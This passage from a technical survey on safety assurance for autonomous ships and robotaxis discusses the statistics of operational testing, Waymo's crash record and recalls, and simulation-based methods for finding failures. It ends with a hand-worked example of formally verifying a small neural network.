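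The team could get an answer much sooner by counting near misses. If crewed ships pass within 400 m of a small craft ten times a year, an autonomous ship would need only about four months without such a pass. But something other than the camera network would have to record the near misses, because a kayak that the network never detected would not appear in its log. Fewer near misses also would not guarantee fewer collisions, because collisions may have different causes.

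### The case against relying on tests

Two papers from 1993 argue that operation alone can't demonstrate the reliability required of the most critical software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. They calculated how long testers would expect to wait for a single failure if they ran several copies at once:

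| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Developers usually fix each fault they find while testing a program. Reliability growth models use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target. At ten inputs per second, the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

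The waiting time grows because frequent faults show up early, so the faults that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large software systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. They also point out that a fix can introduce a new fault and could make the program worse by any amount.

They reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as something an assessor holds beliefs about and updates with evidence. If the assessor starts with no useful beliefs and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another t hours is

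t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. An assessor must see a billion failure-free hours before giving the system an even chance of surviving another billion.

A development method's track record doesn't provide enough evidence either. By a similar formula, if a company's method has produced a sufficiently reliable product n times out of n, an assessor with no other knowledge should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92 percent, which is far too low when the product must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini thought it better to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need such extreme reliability. They cite British nuclear guidelines, which did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in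 10,000 demands.

These arguments concern failure rates near one in a billion hours. They do not rule out demonstrating that a system meets a less strict target, and large fleets can now cover distances that once seemed unattainable.

### Starting with some confidence

Before a vehicle drives its first mile, an assessor usually has some evidence about its safety, such as simulation results or checks on a simple emergency braking system. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with operating experience, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. When there have been few or no failures, the assessor's choice of prior can largely determine the result.

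Conservative Bayesian inference requires less prior information. The assessor might state only that there is a 90 percent chance that the rate is at or below some ambitious target. Of all the prior distributions that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars.

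Let ε be the target the engineers aimed for, θ the assessor's confidence that they reached it, and p the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. When no failures have occurred, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest only just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The number of clean miles needed for final confidence c is then approximately

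n = ln( c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ) / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε to a hundredth of that. At 95 percent confidence, the formula gives:

| Confidence in the target beforehand | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor with strong evidence beforehand therefore needs about a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, while a sceptical one needs more than RAND's figure. (The comparison is loose, because RAND's 95 percent describes how often a bad fleet would pass the test, and the Bayesian 95 percent is a belief about this particular fleet.)

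With 90 percent confidence in a target a hundred times better, the method would reduce the 3 billion hours needed for the aviation requirement to about 750 million, which is still impractical. The saving depends entirely on the prior confidence, θ. If θ were 95 percent, the formula would require no driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on verified safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, or on how often similar products met their targets, but a regulator could reasonably dispute the result.

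A death greatly increases the mileage the method requires. After one death, the fleet would need 3.9 billion miles to show a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, even with 90 percent prior confidence. A conventional Bayesian calculation that treats every rate as equally likely beforehand would require 1.15 billion.

All these figures assume that miles are independent of each other. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to cases where assessors doubt this, for example because one failure may make the next more likely.

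The operating records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to override a vehicle's planned movement. If the monitor's log counts failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms, even a cautious analysis can give a dangerously optimistic result. Some failures are also hard to recognise afterwards. If a ship turns away from a supposed boat and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened without the turn.

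### Waymo's record

The largest published service record for a vehicle that relies on machine learning comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

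| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −86% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |

The intervals in the table are rough calculations from the published differences and treat the human benchmark as exact. The last interval is the widest because it is based on only three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate.

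The benchmark uses police crash reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ greatly from place to place. The human injury-crash rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the injury benchmark to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that aren't reported to police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would still be 74 percent instead of 82.

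The benefit varies by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent below the benchmark rate, while rear-end injury crashes were only 48 percent below it.

Waymo has a stake in the result, but it must report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation. A peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), also presents the method and covers 56.7 million miles.

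*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving, without using mileage figures. This comparison cannot show whether crashes are rarer overall, but its results are consistent with the large reductions in crashes at intersections.

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a harder comparison would leave them out. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims that partly does this by comparing Waymo with the newest human-driven cars. Waymo had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the work with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent. It also doesn't adjust for some differences, such as the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow.

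A more basic criticism is that a low crash rate does not by itself make a vehicle safe. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) proposes that a vehicle must also meet constraints imposed from outside, and suggests replacing "safe" with "acceptable safety". A robotaxi that often breaks a traffic law could fail this definition even if it rarely hits anyone.

The record is still too short to show much about deaths. Waymo does not report them separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison in its areas. Its total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and the three crashes in the last row of the table could include some. At 95 percent confidence, the data would rule out a rate above about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal, or above about 2.9 if all three were. RAND's national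 figure of 1.09 lies at or below both limits. It also includes freeways and country roads, so it isn't the right benchmark for city streets.

### Failures that the averages missed

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator on board. Federal investigators found that it had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator was not watching the road.

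A closed-track test with someone pushing a bicycle across the road might have revealed this problem, and so might an analysis of how the parts interact, like the one described earlier for the ship. Measuring the detection rate would not have revealed it, because the car did detect something. The ship could have a similar fault if its navigation system restarted its count of ten detections whenever the label changed from "kayak" to "dinghy".

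More miles would also have exposed the fault eventually, but would have endangered other road users. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) uses the crash as an example of the danger of letting a system learn in public before it has sensible safety guarantees.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It misidentified the crash as a side impact and pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

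Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor crashes, but it was dangerous here because someone was under the car. A record of crashes per mile would hardly have predicted this. To find the problem, testers would have had to simulate what the car does after it hits a person, including when its sensors misjudge where the impact was. A ship needs the same kind of test, because if it hits a kayak and then moves to a supposedly safer position, its propeller could injure people in the water.

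Waymo's trouble with school buses is a milder case and is still unresolved. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. In December 2025, the company issued a software recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). Waymo says it finished installing the fix on 17 November, before the recall.

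The incidents continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the reported incidents came after the date of the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This suggests that the fix was incomplete, but it does not show that the cars got worse, because the fleet was growing and more people may have been looking for violations.

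Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so the school-bus incidents would not have affected the crash statistics. Engineers could have found the problem by testing many combinations of bus position, road layout and lighting. Once the cars were in service, engineers could find it sooner from a log of every encounter with a stopped bus than from a crash count, provided the car recognised the bus.

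Far more public evidence from operation exists for robotaxis than for autonomous ships. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one unmanned boat stalled and another ran into it, but published accounts do not show whether a learned component caused the collision.

### After an update or a move

Strictly, a safe run is evidence only about the system that completed it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests supporting a reliability claim must use the same software version that the claim covers. Under that rule, the ship's earlier mileage would no longer count once the camera network was retrained, even if the new version were better.

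Waymo's published figures combine data from many software versions. The company argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each to support firm conclusions, and that its separate release process determines whether each new version is safe enough. The combined figures show how often its cars have crashed in the past, but they are weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

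Growth in mileage makes it easier to check each version. Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so its cars drove more than 90 million in the next six months, or at least 15 million a month on average. Over 15 million miles, there would be about 57 injury crashes at the human benchmark rate and 10 at Waymo's past rate. A version that had injury crashes as often as human drivers would therefore be detectable within a month. But one month without a death could only rule out a death rate above 20 per 100 million miles, and a fault involving school buses might not affect the number of crashes.

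Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much an old version's record is worth to a new one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough for the claim in the earlier example. The assessor has some confidence, φ, that the new version is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
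| 80% | 170 million |

Even a 1 percent doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one requires 19 million miles of driving. With 80 percent confidence, the new version needs more driving than the old one did, because the assessor had direct evidence that the old version met its engineering target but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. If the assessor can justify the same direct confidence in the new version, assessing it from scratch may be easier.

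The same calculation applies when an unchanged version moves to new surroundings. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely through the winter and will now operate in summer. Its example assumes that difficult situations make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving, and that there is 90 percent confidence that the car will do no worse in summer. The goal is to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 situations. After 200 failure-free situations in summer, the guaranteed confidence is 84.4 percent without the winter record and 89.9 percent with 1,000 failure-free winter situations added. The winter record raises confidence about as much as 120 more failure-free summer situations would.

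The winter record loses most of its value here even though conditions improved, and conditions can also get harder. Waymo's benchmark comparison covers only surface streets, and the company has acknowledged that its freeway mileage is still limited. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a June 2026 recall, which came after some of the cars drove past ramp-closure signs into those zones.

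In November, California barred Waymo's cars from state freeways. State officials said three had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, for closed freeway lanes and for intersections where a person directs traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871 vehicles, while Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, but hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had not shown how the cars would behave at a closed freeway lane.

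The ship's move from the fjords to the tropical strait is also a change for the worse, because the strait has heavier traffic and unfamiliar boats. If the assessors are at most 1 − θ confident that the strait is no more dangerous than the fjords, the method of Zhao and colleagues cannot guarantee any confidence, however long the ship has sailed safely in Norway. Counting failures per encounter instead of per hour would adjust for the heavier traffic but not for the unfamiliar boats.

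The owner could introduce the ships gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping, in which each safe period supports a prediction about a limited period ahead, and the operator expands only as the predictions improve. Littlewood and Strigini's simple formula shows roughly how this works. After 100 ship-months in the strait without an accident, the chance of getting through the next 10 is 100/110, or 91 percent, but the chance of getting through the next 100 is only 50 percent. The owner would therefore have reason to add a ship or two but not to double the fleet.

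## Can simulated scenarios find failures that trials miss?

In a simulator, the team can run thousands of encounters in the strait before its ships sail there. It can include encounters too dangerous to stage with real kayakers and repeat them all whenever the software changes. The usual method is scenario-based testing. A scenario describes a course of events, such as two vessels crossing in fog, which testers can run many times while varying conditions such as speed and visibility.

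### One crossing encounter

Suppose the ship is heading north at 12 knots and a fishing boat with an outboard motor approaches from starboard, so the ship must give way. The testers vary three parameters:

- the boat's speed, from 4 to 20 knots
- its bearing at the start, from 10° to 110° to starboard
- the visibility, from 2 to 10 nautical miles

Many combinations cannot lead to a collision. The two vessels are on a collision course only if they move sideways at the same speed relative to the line between them:

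v_boat × sin φ = v_ship × sin θ

Here θ is the boat's bearing from the ship's bow, and φ is the angle between the boat's course and the line joining the vessels. At 6 knots, half the ship's speed, the boat can meet this condition only if its bearing is 30° or less. The testers can calculate the boat's course for each remaining combination and use most of their runs to test those combinations.

*Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* describes the main parts of a test system for ships. A digital twin models the ship, including its sensors, engines and rudder. A virtual world provides the weather, geography and other traffic, and a test manager creates the scenarios, runs them and scores the results. The models often come from different companies. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues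 (2026) connect such models by co-simulation, in which each model runs separately, with its internal workings hidden, and exchanges values with the others at set times.

To include the neural network that processes camera images, the simulator has to render an image for every camera at every time step. Replacing the network with a statistical model of its errors takes less computation, but then the simulation doesn't test the network itself.

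A simple score is the closest distance between the vessels minus the required 400 m, so a negative score is a failure. In one scenario, a boat 45° to starboard crosses at right angles to the ship's course at 12 knots in good visibility. The vessels approach each other at 17 knots, or 8.7 metres per second. The network detects the boat one nautical mile away, as its specification requires, which leaves 212 seconds before they would collide. Confirming the boat takes 30 seconds and turning 20° takes another 60.

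The ship therefore completes its turn 122 seconds before the collision would have happened, rather than the required three minutes. If it made the whole turn at the end of those 60 seconds, it would pass about 185 m from the boat and score −215 m. It would have to turn by about 45° to pass at 400 m.

Every component met its specification in this run. The detection range was calculated for a stationary boat, but this one is moving. An engineer could find the problem by hand calculation, but only if they thought to check a fast boat. Testing the network on labelled images would not reveal it.

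With 20 values for each of the three parameters, there are 8,000 combinations. With ten parameters there are about 10 trillion, which would take one computer 19 million years at one minute per run. Latin hypercube sampling is one way to spread a smaller number of runs across the parameter ranges. For 1,000 runs, it divides each parameter's range into 1,000 slices and uses every slice once. This covers each parameter well by itself but leaves nearly all the combinations untested.

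### Searching for a failure

Most scenarios chosen in advance are uneventful, because a reasonably good ship avoids most boats. In falsification, a program uses the results of earlier simulations to search for a scenario in which the ship breaks a requirement. One such scenario is enough to show that the ship does not always meet the requirement.

Torben and colleagues developed a method of this kind for ships in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022). They wrote the requirements, including the COLREGs, in signal temporal logic so that each run gets a score. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that usually fits a smooth surface to the known scores. It predicts the scores of scenarios not yet run and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

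Suppose the model predicts a score of 0.4 for a boat at 10 knots, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two standard deviations lower is still 0.3, so there is little reason to run that scenario. At 18 knots, far from any earlier run, suppose it predicts 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Two standard deviations lower is −0.1, so the program should try that scenario next. It stops when it finds a failure or when the uncertainty is low enough across the whole range.

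Torben and colleagues tried this method on the collision-avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel. They report that the method could cover the range of scenarios in a feasible time, and that it found failures that would have been hard to find by hand or by brute force.

A smooth surface fitted to the scores of simulated runs can miss failures in a camera network. If glare hides a boat only when the sun is within 2° of it, runs with the sun outside that range on either side may score well, and the fitted model will then predict good scores, with low uncertainty, across the range where the network fails.

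Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. This is useful because almost any ship will hit something if the conditions are strange enough. A program controls the disturbances in the simulation and learns by trial and error which ones cause a collision. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, give it these rewards:

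- at each step before the end: log p(a), where p(a) is the probability density of the disturbance a
- at the end, if there was a collision: 0
- at the end, if there was none: −α − c × d

Here d is the closest distance to the other vehicle, and α and c are constants. The first reward favours likely disturbances. The last penalises a near miss less than a wide one, which helps guide the program towards a collision.

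An early use of adaptive stress testing was on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The search looked for near collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, according to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020). It found several categories of them, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the results contributed to the system's certification case.

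Warner and colleagues, some of whom work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, tested a commercial truck planner. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while the simulator adds errors to its perceived position.

| Method | Test runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | about 3% |

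The last two methods each needed 1,000 training runs first. Diffusion-based sampling trains a generative model on the most dangerous disturbances so far, uses it to produce new ones, and repeats. It found only nine collisions, but they were more varied and involved more likely errors, whereas adaptive stress testing tended to find the same kind of collision repeatedly. In four of the nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough. The other five were failures of the planner.

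The program chose the errors to cause crashes, so the 94.6 percent is not a crash rate. The researchers also set the error size as a limit that a sensor should meet, without measuring a real sensor. The failures are still useful because engineers can replay each one and look for its cause.

Sitorus and colleagues use adaptive stress testing on a ship's collision-avoidance system. They train a program to steer several other vessels and cause a collision. They discourage abrupt changes of course because the program could otherwise learn to ram the ship, which would reveal little about the system under test. The trained program worked in different traffic and against another version of the system, so testers might be able to reuse it after an update.

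### Estimating how often failures occur

A classification society also needs to know how often the ship would fail. If testers draw n scenarios at random and the true failure rate is p, the typical relative error of the estimate is about

1 / √(n × p).

Estimating a failure rate with an error of 10 percent requires enough runs to expect about 100 failures. For a rate of one in a million, that takes 100 million runs, consistent with the rule in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). At one minute per run, 1,000 processors would need about 69 days. For a rate of one in a billion, they would need 190 years.

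Importance sampling reduces the number by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then correcting for this. If P(x) is the probability of scenario x in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure counts as P(x)/q(x) of a failure:

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ P(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that failed.

Suppose the ship hits a boat only when the lens is wet and a low sun is behind the boat. This combination occurs in one encounter in 10,000, and the ship then hits one boat in 100, so the overall rate is one in a million. If the testers use the combination in half of 20,000 runs, they should see about 100 collisions. Each counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and

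100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = one in a million.

They get the 10 percent precision with 20,000 runs instead of 100 million.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied this to cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained a neural network to decide when a surrounding car should make a dangerous move and how likely that move should be. To make the training practical, they discarded the moments when no crash was about to happen, more than 99 percent of the total. The test car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives of 400 m in normal simulated traffic and about once in 310 in the altered traffic.

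Estimating the crash rate to within 30 percent took 190 million drives in normal traffic but an average of only 91,000 in the altered traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were 20,000 times as common in the altered traffic, but they carried unequal weights, so the estimate needed about 290 of them instead of 30. For 25 km trips, the reduction was smaller, at about 940 times. The researchers also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 20 million or more in normal traffic.

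The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the testers misjudge which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the ship in the example also hits one boat in a million in ordinary conditions, for a reason nobody suspects, so that the true rate is two in a million. Only 10,000 of the test runs use ordinary conditions, so there is a 99 percent chance that none of them ends in a collision. The estimate would then stay near one in a million, with a misleadingly small margin of error. If one such collision did occur, it would count as about two collisions, and the estimate would jump to about 100 in a million.

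*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes this risk in an earlier method from Feng's group, which used a simplified model of a car to predict which situations were dangerous. If the real car has weaknesses that the model lacks, the test rarely includes the situations that expose them and can underestimate the crash rate. Yang and colleagues instead combine several models and adjust the mixture as results come in, which made testing more efficient in simulated overtaking. A weakness that none of the models has could still go untested.

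*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with an accuracy guarantee for a limited number of runs. Such guarantees still depend on P(x), the assumed frequency of each scenario when the system is in use.

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure in stages. Testers might first estimate how often the ship passes within 400 m of a boat, then how often those encounters come within 300 m, and so on until a collision. If each of six stages has a probability of one in ten, the probability of a collision is one in a million. About 32,000 independent runs would estimate this with a 10 percent error. In practice, the method needs more runs because it makes new scenarios by slightly changing earlier ones, so the runs are not independent. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already used similar techniques on cars,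 but said scenarios with many parameters were a key difficulty.

### When can testing stop?

If the team samples scenarios at random from the operational profile, it can use the earlier rule for a test with no misses to decide in advance how many runs to do. A search that finds no failures in the same number of runs does not support the same claim, because nearly all of those runs may have covered similar encounters.

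The team may also want to know how likely the next run is to reveal a new kind of failure. For random runs, the Good–Turing estimate puts this chance at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If 10,000 runs produced 12 kinds of failure and four of these appeared only once, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 4 in 10,000. The estimate depends on what the team counts as a new kind.

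Scenario coverage measures how many of the listed conditions the tests have included. With 20 values for each parameter in the crossing encounter, full coverage takes 8,000 runs. A measure based only on these inputs counts a run where the other boat passes safely astern the same as one where it forces an emergency turn. Testers can also count events during the run, such as losing sight of a boat and finding it again, or meeting a second boat while turning for the first. Neuron coverage is a poor substitute, as the experiments described earlier showed.

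*The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) describes the possible scenarios as a long tail, from those a ship meets within months to those it meets once in a century. The DNV team would stop testing once the remaining risk is acceptable, but they call deciding which simulations to run, and how many, a major obstacle.

### Is the simulator right?

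All these numbers come from a simulated ship. Feng and colleagues checked their fast method against slow runs in the same kind of simulator. The results agreed, which is good evidence that their correction works, but not that simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. They also focused on roads and moving vehicles and left weather for later work. Rain and glare may matter more to the camera network than anything else in the scenario.

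In 2019, a team from Facebook, Georgia Tech and other institutions tested how well a simulator predicts a robot's real performance. They scanned a laboratory, built a copy of it in the simulator and ran nine navigation programs in both. The correlation between success in the simulator and success in the laboratory was only 0.18, partly because the programs had learned to slide along simulated walls, which the real robot could not do. After the team adjusted the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.84. A search for failures can also turn up collisions that result from errors in the simulator and could never happen in reality.

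The ship's movements are the easier part to validate. The team can order the same turn at sea and in the simulator and compare the tracks. For the cameras, it can stage real encounters with its own boats, recreate each one in the simulator and compare what the network detects. Suppose the network misses 10 of 200 real boats and 8 of their simulated copies, and only one boat is missed both times. The miss rates are similar, at 5 and 4 percent, but the simulator has reproduced just one of the ten real misses, so it would be a poor tool for finding others.

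Tests can also mix real and simulated parts. Porres and colleagues describe a three-level scheme by Perera. Everything is simulated at the first level, a real or model ship meets simulated traffic at the second, and all the vessels are real at the third. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) pairs a simulator with a scale-model vessel. Feng and colleagues' track tests belong to the second level. They use a real car, so its braking and steering do not have to be simulated, but they cannot measure how well its cameras detect real vehicles because the traffic is simulated.

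Learned simulators may make the images more realistic. Developers train a generative model on recordings and use it to create new scenes, so they don't have to build every wave and boat by hand. In February 2026, Waymo described such a simulator, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates both camera and lidar data. It can produce events that the company's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado. *VerifAI*, the study by Koch, Stach and colleagues, included images of ships generated from prompts such as "fleet of ships on the horizon during a storm".

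A generated image can look realistic and still be wrong. If the generator was trained on the same Norwegian voyages as the camera network, it may draw a tropical fishing boat that looks too much like a Norwegian dinghy. The network would then pass the test even though it cannot recognise the real boats. Like the network, the generator may not generalise to unfamiliar conditions, so the team needs real images from the strait to check its accuracy.

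Simulator errors do less harm when engineers are looking for failures than when they are trying to show that a system is safe. If a simulated ship hits a kayak, engineers can investigate that run and discard it if the simulator was at fault. But a claim that the ship is safe because it avoided every kayak depends on the simulator being right, and no particular run stands out for engineers to check.

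### How developers and auditors test ships

Research on ship navigation has made little use of these methods. Of the 132 papers that Porres and colleagues reviewed, 86 used simulation with only 1 to 12 scenarios, often designed by hand. Three used a real or model boat, and the remaining 43 reported no verification or validation at all. Porres and colleagues trained a neural network to pick out challenging scenarios during testing. They used it to create 6,000 scenarios for a learned collision-avoidance system, most of which were challenging.

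Industry has begun to build larger tools. DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* describes a project on fishing vessels in which DNV set out to develop automatic, large-scale simulation tests.

The VerifAI study proposed a procedure for auditors. Fraunhofer CML, a German maritime research centre, carried it out with Germany's Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency. Their survey of 18 AI products for ships found that every one used cameras, for which there was no common data standard. Stach, Koch and colleagues, in *VerifAI* (2024), summarise the audit in three stages:

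1. In the preliminary audit, the authority checks that the manufacturer has divided the system into components, and has given each one a complete ODD, a description of its inputs and outputs, and criteria for success.
2. In the main audit, the authority checks compliance with the regulations, obtains test data that the manufacturer did not use in development, and scores each component. It may record the data, alter existing data or generate new data.
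3. A re-audit follows an event such as a software update or a change in the operating conditions, or takes place after a set time. It can be limited to the components that changed.

The auditor checks whether a component works without examining how, so the same procedure can apply to any kind of AI. Fresh data also address a concern in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (Murray, Rødseth and colleagues, 2022) that a fixed set of test cases may not show how well a model performs in operation. Developers who know the scenarios in advance can keep adjusting the ship until it passes them.

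Testing components one at a time would miss the failure in the crossing encounter, where the network detected the boat at the required distance but the ship still passed too close. Re-auditing only the updated component has the same weakness. If a new camera network detects more boats but loses track of them more often, the unchanged navigation system may turn later than before. The auditor should therefore rerun scenarios with the whole ship after any update that could affect its manoeuvres. Vasanthan and colleagues say the European rules on marine equipment do not explicitly require new software tests after a change.

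They also want experienced people to check the automatic scores, investigate odd results and try their own scenarios, based on past accidents or weaknesses they have noticed. Their discussion paper does not test how many extra failures people would find, but a person might question a manoeuvre like the full circle described earlier despite its passing scores.

A tester who spends a minute on each run can watch about 2,400 runs in a 40-hour week, or 2.4 percent of a set of 100,000. Random spot checks would give a fair picture of ordinary behaviour but would probably miss a rare, strange manoeuvre. The test manager could also select for review runs that barely passed and pairs of nearly identical scenarios in which the ship behaved very differently.

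## What can be proved about a trained network?

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, rather than separate runs, to cover every input in a stated region, even if the region contains infinitely many. A good result in one simulated encounter, by contrast, does not guarantee a good result when the boat starts a metre further left. Formal verification is narrower than verification in the MASS Code's sense, which includes testing. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes it from testing by its provable guarantees. In the simplest case, the verifier either proves that a property holds or returns a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property.

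### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network looks at only two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂, and reports a boat whenever its output y is above zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = 2h₁ − h₂

The neurons h₁ and h₂ are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive sum and replace a negative one with zero. For a test image with x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, y is 0.5 and the network reports a boat. The team wants to prove that the network would still report a boat if x₁ and x₂ each changed by up to 0.1, so x₁ can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

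The quickest method is to carry the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

- h₁ is between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7.
- h₂ is between 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3 and 1.1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.7.
- y is between 2 × 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1 and 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1.

These interval bounds neither prove that y is positive nor provide a counterexample. The figure of −0.1 combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.9, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 1.1, and no image has both values of x₁.

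An exact analysis keeps track of this. Both sums are positive throughout the region, so neither neuron ever outputs zero, and the network simplifies to

y = 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1.

The lowest value is 0.9 − 1.8 + 1 = 0.1 and the highest is 1.1 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.9. The network's output is therefore "boat" for every image in the region. If x₂ could reach 0.7, the claim would be false, because x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.7 give y = −0.2. Anyone can confirm that counterexample by running the network once.

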